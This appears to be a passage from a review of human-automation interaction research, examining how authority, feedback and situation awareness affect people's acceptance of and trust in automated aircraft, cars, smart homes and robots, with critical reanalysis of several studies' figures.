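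Neither experiment measured acceptance. Wen and colleagues note that people tend to favour actions that give them a sense of agency, which is a reason to expect agency to affect acceptance. But Ueda's participants thought they performed best when they felt least in control, and someone who mainly wants good results might be happy to feel less in control.

### What does temporal binding measure?

The case for using binding to measure agency rested on early experiments in which binding disappeared when the action was involuntary. Later experiments undermined that case. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports that mechanical causes also produce binding, without any intentional action. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* describes an experiment that used virtual reality to match what people saw and felt, in time and space, with and without an intentional action. Binding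 was equally large in both cases.

On this evidence, binding reflects people's belief that one event caused another, whether the cause was a person or a thing. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) argues that the early experiments had methodological flaws and that any effect of intention researchers do find is rather small. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* reports that others have proposed that attention and predictability contribute. Wen and colleagues say that binding is a very noisy measure that needs many trials, and that it agrees with people's ratings of agency in some studies but not in others.

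This casts doubt on the time estimates in Berberian's experiment, but not on the ratings. A participant who has just worked out a heading and dialled it in is busier and more attentive than one who has only pressed a button, and that alone could change how long a delay seems. The causal account also has a difficulty here, because the estimates changed across the three lower levels even though the button press caused the manoeuvre just as much at each. Even so, longer estimates do not prove that people had lost a feeling of control that they could not put into words.

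### When the person and the machine disagree

If people mind losing decisions because the machine might decide differently than they would, its authority should bother them most when it does decide differently. Similarly, Wen and colleagues suggest that a driver's sense of agency may depend mainly on whether the car moves as the driver intends.

*The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simulated smart home. Volunteers did small tasks online, such as turning on a lamp. The house responded at one of four levels of automation, intervened rarely or often, and opposed the user's wishes a little or a lot. In a strong conflict, a user might come home and turn on the lights, and the house would turn them off again to save energy. The researchers collected 324 responses and kept 128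 after removing careless ones. The table gives the average scores, and higher scores are more favourable.

| What the house did | Acceptance | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Only obeyed commands | 3.93 | 6.71 |
| Gave information and suggestions | 3.75 | 5.12 |
| Asked for confirmation before acting | 4.43 | 6.35 |
| Acted without asking or reporting | 3.89 | 5.83 |

People liked the house best when it proposed an action and waited for their approval, which matches the airline pilots' preference for consent. They accepted the house that acted without asking about as much as the one that did nothing on its own, so acceptance did not fall steadily as the house took more authority. The house that only offered information had the lowest trust and acceptance, perhaps because some versions of it repeated an energy warning every 30 seconds.

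Conflict lowered acceptance from 4.24 to 3.76, while the frequency of the house's interventions made no difference overall. The effect of the level of automation also depended on conflict, most clearly for trust. People trusted the house that acted alone about as much as the one that only obeyed when there was little conflict, but significantly less when conflict was strong. For acceptance, the same interaction only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and Halvachi and colleagues do not give the averages for each combination of level and conflict, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

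There are other reasons for caution. The 128 people were spread over 16 versions of the experiment, an average of eight in each. It is unclear what a conflict meant at the lowest level, where the house was only supposed to follow instructions. The acceptance questionnaire included statements such as "This system leaves me sufficient control over tasks", so some link between authority and acceptance was built into the measure. At the highest level, the house acted without permission and did not report what it had done, so people may have resented the lack of information as much as the loss of control.

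Disagreement has higher stakes when a car and its driver pass control back and forth. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) is a simulator study of 33 people sharing control with a car that does all the driving in certain conditions but expects the driver to take over on request. The researchers examined how these exchanges affected drivers' sense of agency, trust, perceived danger and agreement with the car's handoff decisions. Agreement is a useful addition to the usual measures. A driver who resents a handoff may think the car picked a bad moment, which better timing would fix, or may object to the car making the choice at all.

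## Does feedback make a system's authority more acceptable?

A driver who resents a car for deciding when to hand over control might resent it less if the car displayed the reason. To test this, researchers need to vary the car's authority and its feedback separately, but the two usually change together.

Suppose an autopilot steers around storms. One version asks the pilot before each turn, and the other turns without asking. Engineers build each version with and without a message explaining the turn, and pilots rate all four designs on van der Laan's acceptance scale, from −2 to +2. The table shows invented scores for three possible outcomes.

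| Autopilot | Only authority matters | Only feedback matters | Feedback matters more when the autopilot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first, gives no reason | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Asks first, gives a reason | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Acts alone, gives no reason | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Acts alone, gives a reason | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The last column shows an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. When no reason is given, losing the right to approve turns lowers the score by 1.6 points (from 0.8 to −0.8). When a reason is given, it lowers the score by only 0.4 (from 1.0 to 0.6). This pattern follows from Norman's argument if poor feedback reduces acceptance in the same way that it causes the other harms he described.

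Giving a reason recovers three-quarters of the acceptance lost when pilots lose authority, but a researcher who reported only averages would miss this. In the last column, the versions that ask first average 0.9 and the versions that act alone average −0.1, a difference of 1.0. Giving a reason raises the average from 0 to 0.8. From these averages, authority and feedback would seem to matter about equally, which is a less useful finding.

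Interactions are also hard to detect. Researchers estimate them by subtracting one difference from another, so the estimate carries the uncertainty of both. With groups of equal size, researchers need about four times as many participants to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

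Researchers have rarely measured acceptance for all four combinations of feedback and authority. Many studies vary only the feedback, and others vary both but measure trust or the sense of agency instead of acceptance.

### Adding feedback without changing authority

*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which people supervised an automated aircraft system. Messages showed them what the system was about to do. The researchers expected these messages to increase acceptance, the sense of control and performance together.

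Their reasoning came from research on the sense of agency. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people feel they have caused an action when they think of it just beforehand, the action matches the thought, and there is no other plausible cause. A message that the aircraft is about to turn right gives the supervisor a matching thought before the turn, but it can't satisfy the last condition, because the supervisor knows that the computer is flying.

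The messages improved both acceptance and performance. Le Goff and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the same principles could help supervisors keep a strong sense of control. Because a message gives people no power over the system, the experiments are good evidence that feedback alone can make automation more acceptable. The messages resemble level 6.5 of the automation ladder, which Olson and Sarter's survey of airline pilots left out.

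Performance also improved, so people may have accepted the system simply because they did better with it. *Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) reports an online experiment that helps to separate these explanations. Sixty people each played 50 short rounds of a cooking game with a software partner, fetching ingredients and serving as many dishes as they could. Half could see the partner's intentions, from its overall goal down to its next movement. The partner was free to act in both groups.

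Players who saw the partner's intentions trusted it more and thought it contributed more to the team, but their scores were no better, so better results can't explain the added trust.

The evidence on acceptance is less direct. Le Guillou and colleagues used the partner's perceived contribution as a proxy for acceptability, reasoning that people who accept a system are willing to delegate control to it. But players might say that a partner contributed a lot without choosing to give it more control. The players who saw the partner's intentions also pressed fewer keys, which is closer to delegation, though they may just have been busy reading the extra information.

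Feedback also helps when automation hands control back to a person. Revell, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *How was It for you*, had 60 people use a driving simulator in which the automation handed over control when it reached its limits. They compared no guidance about the driving situation with three increasingly detailed versions of it. Guidance improved scores on questionnaires about workload and usability.

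Participants disagreed about how much guidance they wanted and in what form, so Revell and colleagues suggest letting drivers customise it. Their results are only indirect evidence about acceptance, because a driver can find a handover easy to manage and still object to having to take over. The guidance was also meant to prepare drivers for the driving task, so it was not purely feedback about the automation.

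### Free and imposed choices

In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, Vantrepotte and colleagues (2022) varied both authority and feedback in a task where participants had to avoid obstacles with a computer's help. Participants could choose which direction to take in some conditions but not in others, and the system either displayed its confidence in a direction or did not.

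Participants rated the system more favourably when it showed its confidence. They also had a stronger sense of agency, felt more confident in the decision and performed better. However, Vantrepotte and colleagues do not report separate acceptability ratings for free and imposed choices, so their study can't show whether people minded having the direction imposed on them, or whether seeing the system's confidence made them mind less.

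Relieving people of the effort of deciding was associated with a stronger sense of agency in this study. This is surprising because, in Berberian's aircraft experiment, people felt less responsible for a manoeuvre when the computer had chosen the heading.

Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, review research that may help explain this. The sense of agency depends partly on how easily people select an action before they carry it out, and an imposed direction requires no selection. But they also cite experiments in which people felt more agency when they had more options, and less when they followed orders. Automating a decision could therefore strengthen or weaken the sense of agency, perhaps depending on how difficult the decision was.

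Pagliari and colleagues suggest that explanations increase the user's sense of agency, which in turn makes the system more acceptable. In the obstacle experiment, agency and acceptability both rose when the system showed its confidence, which fits this idea. But performance also rose, and people may feel more in control of a system and like it more because they are doing well. A doctoral thesis described by the Institut Jean Nicod, a research centre in Paris, also found that explanations can partly restore the sense of agency. This supports the link between explanations and agency, but it doesn't show that greater agency makes a system more acceptable.

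Berberian worked on the aircraft-message, cooking-game and obstacle-task experiments, and on the review. The experiments' agreement is more convincing because they used different tasks, but results from unconnected laboratories are especially useful.

### Cruise control that advises, informs or just acts

In *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, Verberne, Ham and Midden made one of the most direct comparisons of authority with feedback. They asked 61 people to read descriptions of three cruise control systems. One only advised the driver when and how hard to accelerate or brake. Another accelerated and braked by itself and gave the driver the same kind of information. The third also accelerated and braked by itself but gave no information. The table shows the average ratings.

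| Cruise control | Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Acceptability (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| Advises only | 4.78 | Not reported |
| Acts and informs | 4.10 | 0.22 |
| Acts without informing | 3.65 | −0.13 |

Verberne and colleagues compared a system that only advised the driver with one that acted and informed the driver, and one that acted without informing the driver. The last two had the same authority, so the differences between them are effects of feedback. Information raised acceptability by 0.35 points and trustworthiness by 0.45. Among the two systems that informed the driver, letting the car act lowered trustworthiness by 0.68 points, more than the information had raised it. Acceptability did not differ significantly between the advice-only system and either of the others.

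Authority appeared to affect trust, while only feedback appeared to affect acceptability, but the published figures are inconsistent. Half the participants read about cars that shared their driving goals, and half read about cars that did not. Their average acceptability scores across the three systems were 0.58 and −0.10 respectively, so the overall average was 0.24 if the groups were about the same size. To produce that average, the advice-only system must have scored about 0.63.

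That would make it the most acceptable of the three, ahead of the uninformative system by 0.76 points. A study of this size should have detected such a gap easily, so at least one of the figures or test results is probably wrong. If the averages are right, letting the car act lowered acceptability about as much (0.41 points) as leaving out the information did (0.35). The finding that a car that acts was more acceptable when it also gave information is more reliable, because Verberne and colleagues reported that comparison in full and it agrees with an earlier experiment of theirs.

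Even with correct figures, the study could not test for the interaction in the storm example, because that would require a cruise control that neither acts nor informs the driver, which is the same as having no system. A better study could compare a car that asks before braking with one that brakes by itself, testing each with and without giving the driver a reason.

The car's goals affected acceptability more than its feedback did. Participants had ranked comfort, energy efficiency and speed in order of importance. Each car had either the participant's ranking or its reverse, and a matching ranking raised acceptability by 0.68 points. Similarly, people in the smart home experiment were less accepting of a house that went against their wishes. Every description included the car's ranking, so even the uninformative car was not completely opaque.

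The participants read about a car instead of driving one, so they never had to listen to announcements of every change of speed, which could become as irritating as the cockpit feedback Norman complained about. They also rated all three systems, so the lack of information in one may have stood out more than it would on the road.

Drivers who have tried two levels of automation sometimes prefer the higher one. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing* compares partial automation, which the driver has to supervise constantly, with conditional automation, which drives until it prompts the driver to take over. Drivers found conditional automation more satisfying, and 60% preferred it, while 37% preferred partial automation. They also rated it more useful, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Conditional automation relieves drivers of constant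 supervision, which may be why they did not object to its extra authority.

### Crossing a display with control over handoffs

The US Army experiment varied both the panel about the automation's decisions and who decided on handoffs. Each of the 24 aviators spent ten minutes in each of the four combinations. A switch changed colour to suggest a voluntary handoff. When handoffs were forced, the aviator could not start or stop the automation.

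Vogl and colleagues measured the aviators' trust in the automation but did not ask how acceptable they found these arrangements. They used a questionnaire, the share of time that tasks were automated, and an eye tracker. They assumed that people who trusted the automation would spend less time looking at a task it was doing. The table shows the ratings of the automation's performance and the eye-tracking result for the fuel task.

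| Handoff and display | Rated trust in its performance (1 to 7) | Looking time on the fuel task while automated |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no panel | 4.14 | 12.4% |
| Voluntary, with panel | 4.24 | 13.6% |
| Forced, no panel | 3.87 | 18.0% |
| Forced, with panel | 4.03 | 33.3% |

When Vogl and colleagues analysed all the trust measures together, the handoff method had a significant effect (p = 0.002), but the panel (p = 0.098) and the interaction between the two (p = 0.131) did not. They conclude that trust depends mainly on whether people keep control of handoffs, and that information about the automation cannot make up for losing that control.

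The aviators' own ratings give little support to this conclusion. They rated the automation slightly higher when handoffs were voluntary, but the difference was not significant. The only individual measure with a significant effect was time spent looking at the fuel task, and people look at an automated task for reasons other than distrust. An aviator who did not choose when a handoff happened may need to check what has changed. The aviators also scored lower on comprehension when handoffs were forced, so the extra looking could equally be an attempt to recover lost awareness.

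If looking does indicate distrust, feedback did not reduce the effect of forced handoffs. Forced handoffs added about 6 percentage points to looking time without the panel and about 20 with it, the opposite of what we would expect from Norman's argument. But this interaction was not significant either, and 24 people are too few to show whether feedback changes the effect.

The experiment also did not completely separate authority from feedback. The panel gave aviators some authority as well as information, because it let them make limited adjustments to how the automation made its decisions. In the voluntary conditions, aviators learned from the suggestions which task the automation proposed to take or return, so they had advance notice of handoffs. That notice may account for part of the apparent advantage of voluntary handoffs, as in Le Goff's experiments. A fifth condition, with forced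 handoffs after a few seconds' warning, would have been useful.

Aviators scored higher on the radio task when they decided on handoffs themselves, averaging about 69 out of 100, compared with 44 when the automation decided. Their workload ratings hardly differed, ranging from 60 to 62 out of 100 across the four conditions, so deciding on handoffs did not seem to be much of a burden, even with four tasks to do at once.

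### Sounds that hide the robot's share

Morita, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditory Feedback for Enhanced Sense of Agency in Shared Control*, varied authority more finely. Ten students in virtual reality used a hand controller to make a robot gripper follow a moving cube. The computer blended the position of the student's hand with the position of the cube:

gripper position = (1 − α) × hand position + α × cube position

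α is the computer's share of control. When the hand was 4 centimetres from the cube, the gripper was 4 centimetres away with α at 0, 2 centimetres away with α at 0.5, and on the cube with α at 1. The students tried six values of α in silence and with three kinds of sound, whose pitch followed the speed of the hand, the speed of the gripper or an equal mixture of the two. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 9 how much they had controlled the gripper themselves.

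The students felt less in control as the computer's share of control grew. When the shares were equal, they felt more in control with the mixed sound than in silence. The sound made no significant difference at any other level. Morita and colleagues suggest that when the computer's share was low, the hand and gripper moved almost together, so the sounds barely differed, and that when it was high, students could easily see the gripper departing from their movements.

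The feedback helped at only one of the six levels of authority tested. This looks like an interaction between feedback and authority level, but with ten students and a separate test at each level, a single positive result could easily be a fluke. The students also didn't rate how acceptable the arrangement was.

Morita and colleagues designed the sound to blur the distinction between the operator's movements and the robot's, so that operators would credit themselves with the result. This purpose differs from that of the feedback in the other experiments and is close to the opposite of transparency. The sound that followed only the gripper gave students the most direct information about its movement, but it did not significantly increase their sense of agency.

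The experiment therefore points to a risk in the proposal that explanations win acceptance by restoring agency. If a stronger sense of agency is enough for people to accept a system, designers could produce it with feedback that leaves people less certain who is in control. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that creating an illusion of control raises ethical problems, but think these must be weighed against benefits such as keeping operators engaged in the task.

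### How much authority would people grant?

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, instead varied the feedback and asked 206 licensed drivers online how much authority they would give the machine. The drivers saw pictures of two journeys in an automated car. In one, on a motorway, the automated car braked when another car cut in dangerously. In the other, on an empty suburban street, it slowed to 20 kilometres per hour for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind some trees.

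Half the drivers saw a simple display like a satellite navigation system's. The others saw a detailed display showing the information the car was using and what it planned to do. In each scene, the drivers rated their trust and comfort. They also chose the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with, from driving themselves to taking their eyes off the road.

Drivers who saw the detailed display reported significantly different levels of trust and comfort from those who saw the simple one. How much authority they were willing to grant the car, however, depended on the display, the type of road and what had just happened. A driver might therefore let a car with the same display take over in one place but not in another.

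This measure is a more direct test of whether feedback makes authority acceptable than a general rating, because people have to say how much authority they would hand over. But they were responding to pictures and didn't have to take their eyes off a real road. A driver who chooses that level on a screen might not choose it at motorway speed.

Tanevska and colleagues had developed the two displays in a workshop with potential users. Some preferred the simple display and wanted the car to communicate explicitly only in an emergency. Others wanted to be able to check at any moment how the car was interpreting the scene and choosing its actions, and considered this crucial to trusting the car.

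## Does better situation awareness explain greater acceptance?

People want to check how a car is interpreting the road, which suggests that feedback improves their situation awareness and that better awareness makes them more willing to share authority with the machine. But they might also like feedback because it seems courteous or makes the work easier, regardless of what they learn from it. If better awareness explains acceptance, designers can take a popular display as a sign that its users are well informed; otherwise, they have to test awareness and acceptance separately.

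### Splitting the effect of feedback

Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose they assign pilots at random to an autopilot that explains its turns or to one that doesn't. They test awareness with SAGAT's factual questions and measure acceptance from −2 to +2. They find (in invented numbers) that:

- the explanations raise SAGAT scores by 10 percentage points (*a*);
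- among pilots with the same version of the autopilot, each extra point on SAGAT goes with 0.03 more acceptance (*b*);
- the explanations raise acceptance by 0.50 in total (*c*).

Indirect effect, through awareness = a × b = 10 × 0.03 = 0.30

Direct effect, by every other route = c − (a × b) = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

Awareness would then account for three-fifths of the gain in acceptance. To get these figures, researchers fit one equation that predicts awareness from feedback and another that predicts acceptance from both feedback and awareness. As *Methods for Modeling Autocorrelation and Handling Missing Data in Mediation Analysis* explains, they usually judge the indirect effect by whether its confidence interval excludes zero.

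Most researchers no longer require a significant total effect before they look for an indirect one, according to *Negative parenting behaviour as a mediator of the effects of telephone-assisted self-help*, a study of a programme for parents. One reason is that opposing effects can cancel out. If an autopilot's frequent messages raise acceptance by 0.30 because they inform pilots, but lower it by 0.30 because they irritate them, the total effect is zero even though better awareness increases acceptance.

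*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to automated driving, with emotions instead of awareness as the mediator. Better performance by the car raised trust by 1.85 points, of which 0.87 came through people's feeling of confidence. Feeling confident is so close to trusting the car that the 0.87 may partly come from measuring the same attitude twice. Awareness, by contrast, is clearly different from acceptance, at least when researchers test it with factual questions.

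A simple correlation between awareness and acceptance can't replace this analysis. Suppose pilots with explanations average 60% on SAGAT and 0.5 on acceptance, while pilots without them average 50% and 0. Suppose also that within each group, pilots with better awareness are no more accepting than the others. Then *b* is zero, and awareness doesn't explain the difference in acceptance between the groups. But awareness and acceptance will still correlate across the pooled groups, because the explanations raised both.

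According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency increased both situation awareness and dependence on automation. This result fits the proposed chain, but it would fit equally well if transparency increased each one separately.

Even in a full mediation analysis, *b* is only a correlation, because researchers can assign explanations at random but not awareness. Workload is the most obvious factor that could distort it. Endsley and colleagues found that awareness fell as workload rose, and overworked people may also resent the system they are working with. If explanations make the job easier, awareness and acceptance could both rise as a result, making it look as if awareness had increased acceptance. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* deals with distorting factors like this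 one, which arise after the treatment. Acceptance could also increase awareness, since people who like a system may pay more attention to what it displays.

Few studies have the data to test, even imperfectly, whether better situation awareness explains greater acceptance. Only nine of the 17 transparency experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed measured awareness. In a later experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues found that transparency increased trust and perceived usability, but they did not measure awareness. Transparency also lowered workload, which alone may explain why people liked the system more.

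### Warnings about stopped cars

Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, argue that better situation awareness helps drivers trust an automated car. A driver who is busy with another task has to keep checking that the road has not become too difficult for the automation. If the car helps the driver foresee problems, the driver can trust it and stop checking.

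They tested this with 30 drivers in a simulator. The car kept its lane and speed on a motorway but could not steer around a stopped vehicle. If the driver did not take over, the car would brake hard at the last moment. Meanwhile, the drivers earned points towards a cash bonus by finding the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen, and lost points for getting too close to a stopped vehicle.

Each driver did three sessions of about ten minutes each. In one, the car gave no messages. In another, a voice announced "Stopped vehicle ahead". In the remaining session, the voice added either "No action needed" or "Take control now", depending on which lane the stopped vehicle was in. After each session, the drivers rated their situation awareness, using SART, and their trust in the car.

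| Measure | No message | Announcement only | Announcement and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (part of SART) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Overall SART score, as published | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Trust | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |

The announcement alone produced 2.8 points of the 3.5-point gain in trust without changing drivers' understanding. The instruction then improved their understanding but did not significantly increase their trust. If trust depended on understanding, the two should have risen together.

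The overall SART scores are less clear. Petersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the announcement and no message, but they may have miscalculated. Their formula subtracts the demand ratings, yet the published scores for these two sessions equal understanding plus supply. Subtracting demand gives a score of 5.1 with no message and 5.9 with the announcement. The whole increase comes from drivers finding the session less demanding and having more attention to spare, so they may have trusted the car more because the drive felt easier.

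Petersen and colleagues conclude that situation awareness promotes trust. But they labelled the sessions by how much awareness they expected the messages to provide, so their result is only that the messages promoted trust. They did not test whether trust grew most in the drivers whose awareness improved most. They did test an interaction, and found that trust was associated with better touchscreen scores mainly when the car gave instructions as well as announcements. This suggests that trust is more useful when people know what they have to do, but it does not show how they came to trust the car.

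The changes in monitoring can also be interpreted in more than one way. Petersen and colleagues treat less time spent looking at the road as a sign of trust, and it was sensible for drivers to look away when a voice would warn them. But a driver who looks away also misses whatever the voice does not announce. The causation may therefore be partly reversed, with feedback increasing trust and trust reducing awareness. SART could easily fail to detect this loss because drivers rate their own awareness.

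Drivers who received instructions also took over later than those who heard only the announcement, after an average of 9.9 seconds instead of 8.0. Without any messages, drivers took over after 9.1 seconds, which was not significantly different from either average. Petersen and colleagues interpret the delay with instructions as a sign of trust, but the instruction "Take control now" came about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, so the drivers may have been waiting for it.

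Other driving studies give the chain little more support. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared explanations designed for perception, comprehension and projection. People trusted the car most with explanations designed for comprehension, and significantly less with those designed for projection. More information therefore did not always increase trust, although these levels describe the explanations, not what people learned from them.

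*Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024) had 394 people in Australia watch short videos of automated driving and answer questions about awareness, trust, stress and acceptance. When the display showed the car's intended path, participants felt less stressed, found the system more useful and were more willing to use such cars. Boxes around other road users also made participants rate the system as more useful and made them more willing to use such cars. The paper does not list better awareness among the benefits of either display, so lower stress is at least as plausible an explanation for the greater acceptance.

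### Pilots who preferred to stay involved

Pilots' preferences also did not match their awareness in a NASA experiment. In *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, Schutte, Goodrich and Williams used 24 general aviation pilots to compare three ways of flying a simulated aircraft. In manual flight, the pilot steered throughout. Under full automation, the aircraft followed the planned route while the pilot monitored it.

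The third option was a simplified version of NASA's Haptic Flight Control System, in which the pilot points the aircraft along a straight section of the route and pulls a trigger on the control stick. The automation holds that course until the section ends, and the pilot must then steer towards the next one. This keeps the pilot involved at every turn without requiring them to fly by hand all the time. In the full concept, the stick also moves as the automation flies, so the pilot can see and feel what the automation is doing.

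Pilots answered 149 of 224 SAGAT questions about the flight correctly with the simplified control (67%) and 138 of 224 under full automation (62%). The difference was not significant. But when asked to choose one option for flying with no other tasks, 15 pilots chose the simplified control, six chose full automation and three chose manual flight. When they also had to do sums and watch for dots outside the window, the figures were 16, seven and one.

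Such a small difference in awareness seems unlikely to explain such a strong preference. Schutte and colleagues suggest that they asked too few questions, usually three or four per flight, to detect a larger difference. Flights in which the automation switched off without warning provide better evidence that the simplified control kept pilots informed. Pilots noticed after an average of 26 seconds with the simplified control, compared with 117 seconds under full automation.

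However, the pilots using the simplified control had to re-engage the automation after each turn, so they discovered the fault when the automation would not engage. Under full automation, the aircraft kept circling until somebody noticed. This agrees with Norman's point that people get feedback from doing a task themselves, but it doesn't show that the pilots using the simplified control knew more before the failure.

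The options also differed in authority, feedback and workload at once. Pilots found the simplified control less mentally demanding than manual flight, and some may have chosen it because it let them keep making the turns. A forced choice can't show how acceptable each option was, since a pilot might have been happy with all three. If pilots had rated each option, Schutte and colleagues could have checked whether those who gained the most awareness from an option also liked it most.

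### Four displays for airline crews

Another NASA team, Evans, Young and colleagues, did collect acceptability ratings in *Analysis of Pilot Feedback Regarding the Use of State Awareness Technologies*. They added four displays, one at a time, to a simulated cockpit modelled on the Boeing 787. Eleven airline crews flew about 20 flights each, many with failures or late changes of plan. After each flight, both pilots completed a questionnaire that included SART and, for the new displays, an acceptability rating from 1 to 7. The table compares pilots' awareness with the new displays to their awareness with the standard cockpit in matching scenarios.

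| Display | Awareness of the pilot flying | Awareness of the pilot monitoring | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits within which the aircraft can manoeuvre | Higher | About the same | High |
| Where the automation will take the aircraft and change mode | Higher | Higher | High |
| Which data and systems have failed, with shorter checklists | Higher | Higher | High |
| Warnings that the aircraft will be too high and fast, or too low and slow | Lower | Higher | Average |

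The display of failed systems best fits the idea that better awareness leads to greater acceptance. It substantially raised awareness, and monitoring pilots gave it the highest acceptability rating of all. But it also spared them long checklists, and their workload fell markedly. Lower workload automatically raises a SART awareness score and is a good reason to like a display, so it could explain both results.

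Monitoring pilots liked the display of manoeuvring limits even though it barely changed their awareness. Their awareness rose with the predictive warnings, but they found that display only average. The pilots' comments help explain why. Some of the warnings were wrong, the wording was awkward, and one pilot thought the display bordered on "too much information".

Flying pilots reported less awareness with these warnings than with the standard cockpit, but they rated the warnings above 4 for acceptability on average, where 4 meant that they liked a technology and would use it but wanted improvements. People can therefore accept a display that leaves them feeling less aware, perhaps because they expect a better version to help.

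These comparisons are rough. Each change in awareness comes from only 14 to 18 pairs of flights, and the differences between flying and monitoring pilots were not statistically significant. Evans and colleagues also did not report whether individual pilots who gained more awareness gave higher acceptability ratings. With only four displays, a pattern in the averages could easily arise by chance.

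### Two ratings from the same person

When people rate their awareness and their attitude to a system on the same occasion, anything that affects how they answer questionnaires in general can make the two ratings agree. A pilot may rate both awareness and the display highly after a smooth landing, or rate both low after a bad flight. Some people also give high ratings to almost everything.

If mood accounts for 40% of the variation in both awareness and acceptance ratings, and nothing else connects them, the ratings will still correlate at 0.40. A researcher might take this as good evidence that awareness leads to acceptance. A larger sample won't fix the problem, because it only makes the estimate of this misleading correlation more precise.

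*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports a pattern of this kind for trust and usability. Participants made 120 decisions with an automated adviser and then completed both questionnaires. Trust and usability ratings correlated strongly, but usability correlated only moderately with how often people made the right decision. People may have good reasons to trust a system that is easy to use, but their general impression of the session probably also contributed to the correlation between the ratings.

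The choice of measure can affect whether awareness seems to explain acceptance. In Schutte and colleagues' study, pilots rated their awareness of the flight's progress significantly higher with the simplified control than under full automation, but their SAGAT scores did not differ significantly. A researcher who had only the self-ratings would have concluded that pilots preferred the system that made them more aware.

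Self-ratings could still be relevant to acceptance, because people may accept a system when they feel well informed, whether or not they are. To test this, researchers could include SAGAT and SART in the same mediation analysis and see which accounts for more of the effect. They should also measure acceptance on a different occasion, or observe whether people leave the system on.

### Changing what people know

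A stronger test would raise people's awareness without changing the system, for example through training. If they then accepted the system more readily, the reason could not be a more attractive display or a lighter workload from a new interface. Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) used a suitable design in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, though for a different purpose.

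Their 66 participants supervised two simulated ground robots that drove themselves on a search mission. The robots slowed for some hazards and stopped to ask for help with others. Participants could take over the driving, and had to correct any robot that flagged the wrong object. After the first mission, they reviewed what had happened and then did a second on a new map.

One group reviewed a replay that used colours to mark hazards and to show whether a robot was driving itself, slowing, stopped or under human control. The replay also showed the participant's own inputs. A second group watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third only discussed the mission with the experimenter.

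Average SAGAT scores rose from 22 to 24 out of 30, a borderline significant increase. The type of review made no significant difference. Among the 28 people who started with below-average scores, awareness improved by 72% with the enhanced replay and 22% with the screen recording, but this difference was not quite significant. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the replay helps people who start with low awareness, which is more than the result supports. Every group had a review, so practice may also explain the overall improvement.

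Dallas and colleagues did not measure trust or acceptance, so their experiment can't show whether people who understood the robots better were happier to share control with them. A repeat could add an acceptance questionnaire after each mission and a group that did the second mission without a review. Such experiments can measure both awareness and attitudes. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), researchers gave participants a trust questionnaire and paused each trial four times for SAGAT questions, in virtual reality and with real robots.

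## When does feedback fail to earn acceptance, or earn it wrongly?

People can come to like a system without knowing any more about what it is doing, so feedback might also make them like a system that does its job badly. To test this, researchers have to vary both how reliable the system is and how much it reveals. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) varied both in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, a follow-up to their 2022 obstacle experiment.

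### Reliability against feedback

The researchers analysed data from 34 of the 40 participants, excluding six whose estimates of time intervals had little relation to the actual intervals. On each of 432 trials, participants watched a cloud of dots for 0.8 seconds, judged whether it was drifting left or right, and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. As in the earlier experiment, the computer sometimes chose for them, and in half the trials the screen showed the computer's confidence in each direction.

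The participants worked with three versions of the computer system, one worse at the task than they were, one about as good, and one better. A tick or a cross after each trial showed whether the choice had been right. After each block of trials, participants rated how useful and satisfying the system was. The table shows how much reliability and feedback changed these ratings.

| Comparison | Satisfaction: difference in points | Satisfaction: partial eta squared | Usefulness: difference in points | Usefulness: partial eta squared |
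|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable system against least reliable | 35.4 | 0.842 | 21.8 | 0.636 |
| Confidence shown against confidence hidden | 4.3 | 0.170 | 4.8 | 0.221 |

Partial eta squared compares the variation that a factor produces with the variation left unexplained:

partial eta squared = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

A value of 0.842 means that reliability produced more than five times as much variation in satisfaction as remained unexplained (0.842 against 0.158). Showing the system's confidence produced about a fifth as much as remained unexplained (0.170 against 0.830). Each calculation ignores the variation due to other factors, so the two values are not shares of one total, and here they add up to slightly more than 1.

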